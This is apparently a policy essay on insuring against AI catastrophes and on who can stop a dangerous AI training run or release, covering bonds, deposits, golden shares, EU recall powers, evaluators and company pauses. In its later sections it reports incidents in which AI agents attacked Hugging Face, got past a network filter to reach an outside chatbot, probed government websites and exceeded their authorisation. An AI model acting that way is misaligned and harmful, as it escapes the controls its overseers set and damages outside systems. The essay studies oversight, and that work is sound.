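A compulsory deposit is simpler. Before releasing a model, the developer would deposit $10 billion with a public body. It would get the money back with interest if several years passed without serious harm. Mining companies in many places already have to provide financial security for restoring the land. If the law reserved the deposit for injured people, the company could not spend it on more chips, and its suppliers and lenders could not claim it in a bankruptcy.

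The deposit would cost the developer the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the deposit earned 4% and other investments would have earned 10%, the cost would be $600 million a year. That is more than a $10 billion insurance policy would cost at the nuclear rate, but less than the $1 billion it would cost at 10% of the limit. With a deposit, the developer still bears its own losses, so it has no less reason to be careful, whereas insurance can make it careless.

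| Arrangement | Whose money? | Share of a $100 billion loss | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover, $300 million | Insurers' | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Catastrophe bond, $1 billion | Investors' | 1% | 0.01% |
| Trout's mandate, $2 billion | A mutual's or an insurance pool's | 2% | 0.02% |
| Deposit, $10 billion | The developer's | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pool of five developers, $50 billion | The developer's and its rivals' | 50% | 0.5% |

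### Would insurers make developers safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance care at least as much about inspections as about payouts. Their best example is American Nuclear Insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the company keeps nuclear engineers on staff, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find. It has no competitor for the compulsory cover, so no rival can take a customer that the company has helped make safer. But federal inspectors supervise the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers have contributed to the industry's safety record.

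Cyber insurance is less encouraging. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and set shallow security requirements, which they enforced inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped finance criminals by paying ransoms. Some did require basic protections such as a second login step, but insurers could profit without making anyone safer. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid only about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums.

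A single mutual for a few developers would look more like nuclear insurance than cyber insurance. It would still need people who can judge a frontier model, and nearly all of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, which would help, though an engineer on loan may hesitate to fail her own employer. Underwriters at other insurers can't always examine the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos left them pricing "uncertainty rather than risk". AIUC makes its customers pass tests every quarter, but it covers each customer for at most $50 million, which gives it little leverage over a company with Anthropic's revenue.

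Liability law also affects an insurer's incentive to improve safety. Trout points out that under negligence rules, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer would want every developer to meet the usual standard, but might not want to pay for research that raises it, since a higher standard would expose all its customers to more claims. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for every accident, so better safety always saves it money.

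Insurance can even discourage honest reporting inside a company. After the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies agreed to internal safety controls, the investor David Sacks suggested that insurers might use a safety problem reported under the accord to deny directors personal liability cover. That risk would make directors take such reports seriously, but it might also discourage managers from writing them.

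### When caps and public money subsidise risk

Every version of the nuclear scheme relieves somebody of part of the loss. Whether that is a subsidy depends on what the company could otherwise have paid. Suppose the law capped a developer's liability at $10 billion. In a $10 trillion disaster, a developer with $237 billion would pay $227 billion less than without the cap, but victims would go almost entirely unpaid either way. If the odds of that disaster were 1 in 10,000, the cap would cut the developer's expected bill from $23.7 million to $1 million, both small next to the $1 billion of expected harm. In a $200 billion accident, which the developer could have paid for in full, the cap would shift $190 billion of the loss to victims or taxpayers. A cap therefore does the most damage in accidents where ordinary liability would have worked. If lawmakers want a cap at all, it should be no lower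 than the developer's total assets.

Public backstops carry the same danger. The United States has covered part of insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002, after the September 11 attacks drove insurers out of that market. AIUC's industry report cites evidence that this has worked as a subsidy and encouraged carelessness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors the nuclear model, in which private money pays first, and notes that the government has earned a modest net profit from it. That profit is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because a government that charges too little to cover rare disasters can still profit for years before one happens.

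A government that promises to pay can ask for something in return, such as security standards, disclosure or Trout's risk-based fees. Without such a scheme, it would probably still have to help the victims of a large disaster, but it would not have charged the developer anything. Trout thinks the worst design is a fund that compensates victims out of a flat tax, like the American fund for oil spills, because no company pays less for being careful. He thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

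CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on AI incidents before activating it. That is sensible for correlated losses of a few billion dollars but less useful for a $10 trillion disaster, because thousands of reports about faulty chatbots would be little help in estimating its odds. The law should also define in advance which events the backstop covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war, before settling in January 2024.

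Even the federal government would struggle to pay for a $10 trillion loss, which is more than it spends in a year. Much of the money would come from the people who had just suffered the disaster, through taxes, borrowing or inflation. Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is existential. For losses of that size, a public scheme protects people mainly through its upfront fee, which gives the developer a reason to make the model safer or not to train it.

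## Rights to stop a dangerous step before harm occurs

A developer that faces a fee, a fine or a lawsuit can still release its model if it expects to earn more than it pays. A stopping right lets somebody else block the release even then.

The case for such rights is that paying damages after a disaster cannot make up for some losses. A court can order a company to pay a dead woman's family, but it cannot compensate her. A ruined company also cannot pay in full. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, injured people recovered about 2.4 cents on the dollar. Protection against such losses has to work before the harm occurs. If a step is irreversible, protection has to work before the step is taken, as with publishing a model's weights, since no regulator can recall the copies.

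Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* argues that safety rules work better than lawsuits when injurers could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit, but worse when injurers know far more about the risk than regulators do. A frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, but it also knows its model better than any outsider. Whoever holds a right to stop a dangerous step therefore needs a way to learn what the developer knows.

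### What a stopping right is worth

In the earlier release gamble, a new model has a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $30 billion. Suppose someone can hold the model back for 60 days while the developer fixes the flaw. This helps only if the holder of the right notices the danger and acts in time, and nobody overrules the decision. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 80%, the right prevents a fifth of the expected harm:

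0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $30 billion = **$6 billion**

Mistaken stops cost much less. If the holder also delays one in ten safe models, at $2 billion per delay, the expected cost is about $0.2 billion per model. But a holder who sees everything and has no power to stop a step can prevent harm only by persuading someone else.

### The government's share in US Steel

A golden share is a special share that gives a government a veto over some of a company's decisions. The United States acquired one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. It carries no dividends and no general vote. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, the government can appoint one director and block the company from:

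- cutting the investment that Nippon promised;
- changing its name, moving its headquarters or reincorporating abroad;
- moving production or jobs abroad;
- making large acquisitions of competing American businesses;
- taking certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

S&P Global (2025) reports that U.S. Steel needs written consent from Donald Trump, or a person he chooses, while he is president. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. In November 2025, Trump gave the power to consent to a Commerce Department official and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the government's director (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump, 2025).

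By then the White House had threatened to use the share. In September 2025, US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though it planned no layoffs among the roughly 800 workers. It reversed the decision the same month. AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025) reports that the White House credited its threat for the reversal, but the company would not discuss the claim.

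A government could ask an AI developer for a share with veto rights like the one in US Steel, but the danger would be harder to see. Everyone in Granite City would notice if the steel plant stopped running, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI developer knows when a training run begins. The vetoes would also need to change. The government used its power at US Steel to keep a plant running, and a veto over idling facilities could let it forbid an AI developer to pause. A share meant to protect outsiders should allow vetoes only over steps forward, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model.

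### Europe's power to take a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks the 3% fine, but it might pay the fine if continuing to sell the model is worth more.

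The Commission usually has to take other steps before it can impose a restriction. It can demand information first. The Act, in a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, then lets it evaluate the model itself or send independent experts. After that, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. Developers have a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

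The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

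etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, because it does not want to rely on what developers tell it. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began. The Act's wording on restrictions concerns a model's supply to the market and does not mention training or internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a sales ban would not have stopped the attack. A request to reduce systemic risk might also apply to training and internal use.

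The American government relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks them for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The review is voluntary, so officials could not use it to block a release they found dangerous. It is also confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the rules. Without them, the public cannot know what officials look for.

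### Evaluators, auditors and board committees

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei cited bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison omits what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only access and a right to publish has none of these powers.

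Evaluators could still influence people who have power. If Anthropic's directors ignored an evaluator's specific written warning, shareholders would have much better evidence of bad faith than they had against Boeing's board in 2026. This gives evaluators influence only if their contracts allow them to go to the board.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of directors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

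The committee is potentially stronger than the auditor, because a board can authorise some of its members to halt a release. But those members depend for their seats on whoever elects the board. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk could replace most directors who blocked a model he wanted. The auditor has no authority to halt a release, and an audit often comes too late to stop the step it examines.

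| Holder | What triggers a stop? | What can the holder see? | How fast? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, through a share like US Steel's | A decision on the list of vetoes | Public plans, and what its director learns | Within weeks at Granite City | Perhaps a court |
| European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Documents and models, on request | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |
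| Embedded evaluators | Nothing: they can only warn | Roughly what employees see | A warning could take hours | Managers |
| Auditor under the accord | Nothing enforceable | What the company shows | Usually after the event | Managers and directors |
| Board committee under the accord | Whatever the board decides | What managers report | Days, if it has authority | The full board and whoever elects it |
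| The company's managers | Their own judgment | Nearly everything the company knows | At once | The board |

OpenAI's safety committee, which can already hold back a release, falls between the last two rows.

### When companies stop themselves

Managers know the most and can act the fastest, so a company's promise to stop itself would be the best protection if outsiders could rely on it. Anthropic made such a promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

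Nobody outside the company could have made Anthropic keep the pledge. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, not for rewriting it, so a company can withdraw a promise just before keeping it would become expensive. A law or a large customer's contract could prevent this by requiring a year's notice before any weaker framework takes effect.

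OpenAI had made a similar promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for a halt to further development of any model with "critical" capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In this training, which was preparing the models for deployment, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. No American regulator had ordered the pause or could have extended it under the AI laws then in force, and the Commission's first requests came no earlier than the end of the pause.

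The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it made that judgment itself. An outsider could not have checked which work the pause covered or extended the pause.

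A few days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Outsiders had more formal power in this case, because the Commission could have sought to keep the model off the European market if it had learned of the problem and finished its procedure in time. But the Commission could not have stopped a release in the United States, and shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally.

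These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue and time for safety. They are weaker evidence of what it will do when a rival is about to overtake it, or when nobody outside the company knows about the problem. Hugging Face had announced the July attack a month before OpenAI announced its first pause.

### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can refuse to proceed, and who is accountable for a decision to go ahead? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, although a company that has never stopped anything can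 pass by admitting it.

One proposal would require the company to record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary, but only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

The supervisor would be a team inside the company, paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. It could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

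Developers would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking need not be faster than building, but it is dangerous for a company to build up "review debt" by starting the next model before it has resolved serious questions about the last one. Each developer would state in advance which checks it must finish before going further. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

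Any developer could publish its answers next week without waiting for its rivals. The supervisor's power to stop a dangerous step would come later, through a contract that takes effect only once enough developers have signed. Because a developer could still withdraw from the contract, Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers and cloud providers to do business only with supervised developers, and governments eventually to require supervision by law.

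Publication would cost little and show outsiders which companies have nobody who can stop a dangerous step, but it would not stop one by itself. There is little evidence that the full plan would work. The paper lists fifty older arrangements, from football referees to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line, but its authors chose them as illustrations and do not claim that they prove anything about AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

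### Political misuse

A government could use a veto to reward its friends or save jobs before an election. Granite City is an ambiguous example. According to S&P Global, the agreement with Nippon barred the company from closing, idling or selling the plant before June 2027, with some exceptions. The steelworkers' union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. If the union is right, the White House merely enforced a promise. But outsiders cannot check this because, as Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* notes, the agreement is not public.

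The temptation to use a golden share as leverage would be stronger with an AI developer. If the government had held one in Anthropic during their dispute over military uses of Claude, it could have blocked the company's next model until the company gave in.

The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on such powers. In 2002 it struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not know when the minister would object. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because Belgium required no prior approval, and its minister had to act within strict time limits and give formal reasons that a court could review. In 2003 the court rejected Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA, as well as Spanish rules that gave officials very broad discretion, even though those rules would expire after ten years.

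These rulings protect the free movement of capital within the EU and do not bind the US government, but their conditions would suit an AI veto. The Belgian model relies on objecting after the event, which is useless once a developer has published a model's weights. For irreversible steps, the test in the Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003) is a better guide. It allows a government to require approval in advance if companies know the objective criteria beforehand and anyone affected can go to court.

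### Slow or uninformed vetoes

OpenAI's own engineers needed about two months to understand what their agents were doing. A small team of officials with a month's access could easily miss a flaw, or misread a test and block a safe model. Supervisors also hesitate to use their strongest powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and intervened many times, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

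To act quickly enough, stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. An AI supervisor could likewise impose a short stop as soon as an agent left its test environment, without first proving that the agent was dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent body extend an emergency stop, and would give the developer a fast appeal. They would also make supervisors record decisions not to act, so that a supervisor who ignored a warning would have to explain why.

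None of this helps if a system does its damage faster than a person can respond. In that case, a refusal is only useful before the developer runs the system.

### Rivals who keep going

The hardest objection to a stopping right, which Anthropic's revised policy reflects, is that if one developer stops and its rivals don't, the public may face the same danger anyway. If there were an even chance that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, the right's $6 billion benefit would fall to $3 billion, or $2.8 billion after subtracting the cost of mistaken stops.

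The right could do harm if stopping a release lets a more reckless company take the lead. In the example, the holder stops about one release in ten. The benefit would disappear if each stop raised a rival's chance of causing a $3 trillion disaster by about 0.9 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 1.9%. Nobody can measure that effect, and a company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to exaggerate it.

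A contract that takes effect only when enough developers have signed would reduce the risk, among those who sign, that a restriction favours a less careful rival. Europe can already restrict any company that sells there, wherever it is based, so its restrictions need not favour a less careful foreign rival in that market. Neither approach covers secret military projects or developers that refuse the contract and stay out of Europe. Governments would need to inspect each other's work to cover these, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites.

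What a developer has to stop also affects how much of its lead it loses. It could lose its place at the frontier if it halted all training for six months, but it would lose very little by keeping one agent inside its test environment for a few days. That shorter stop could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.
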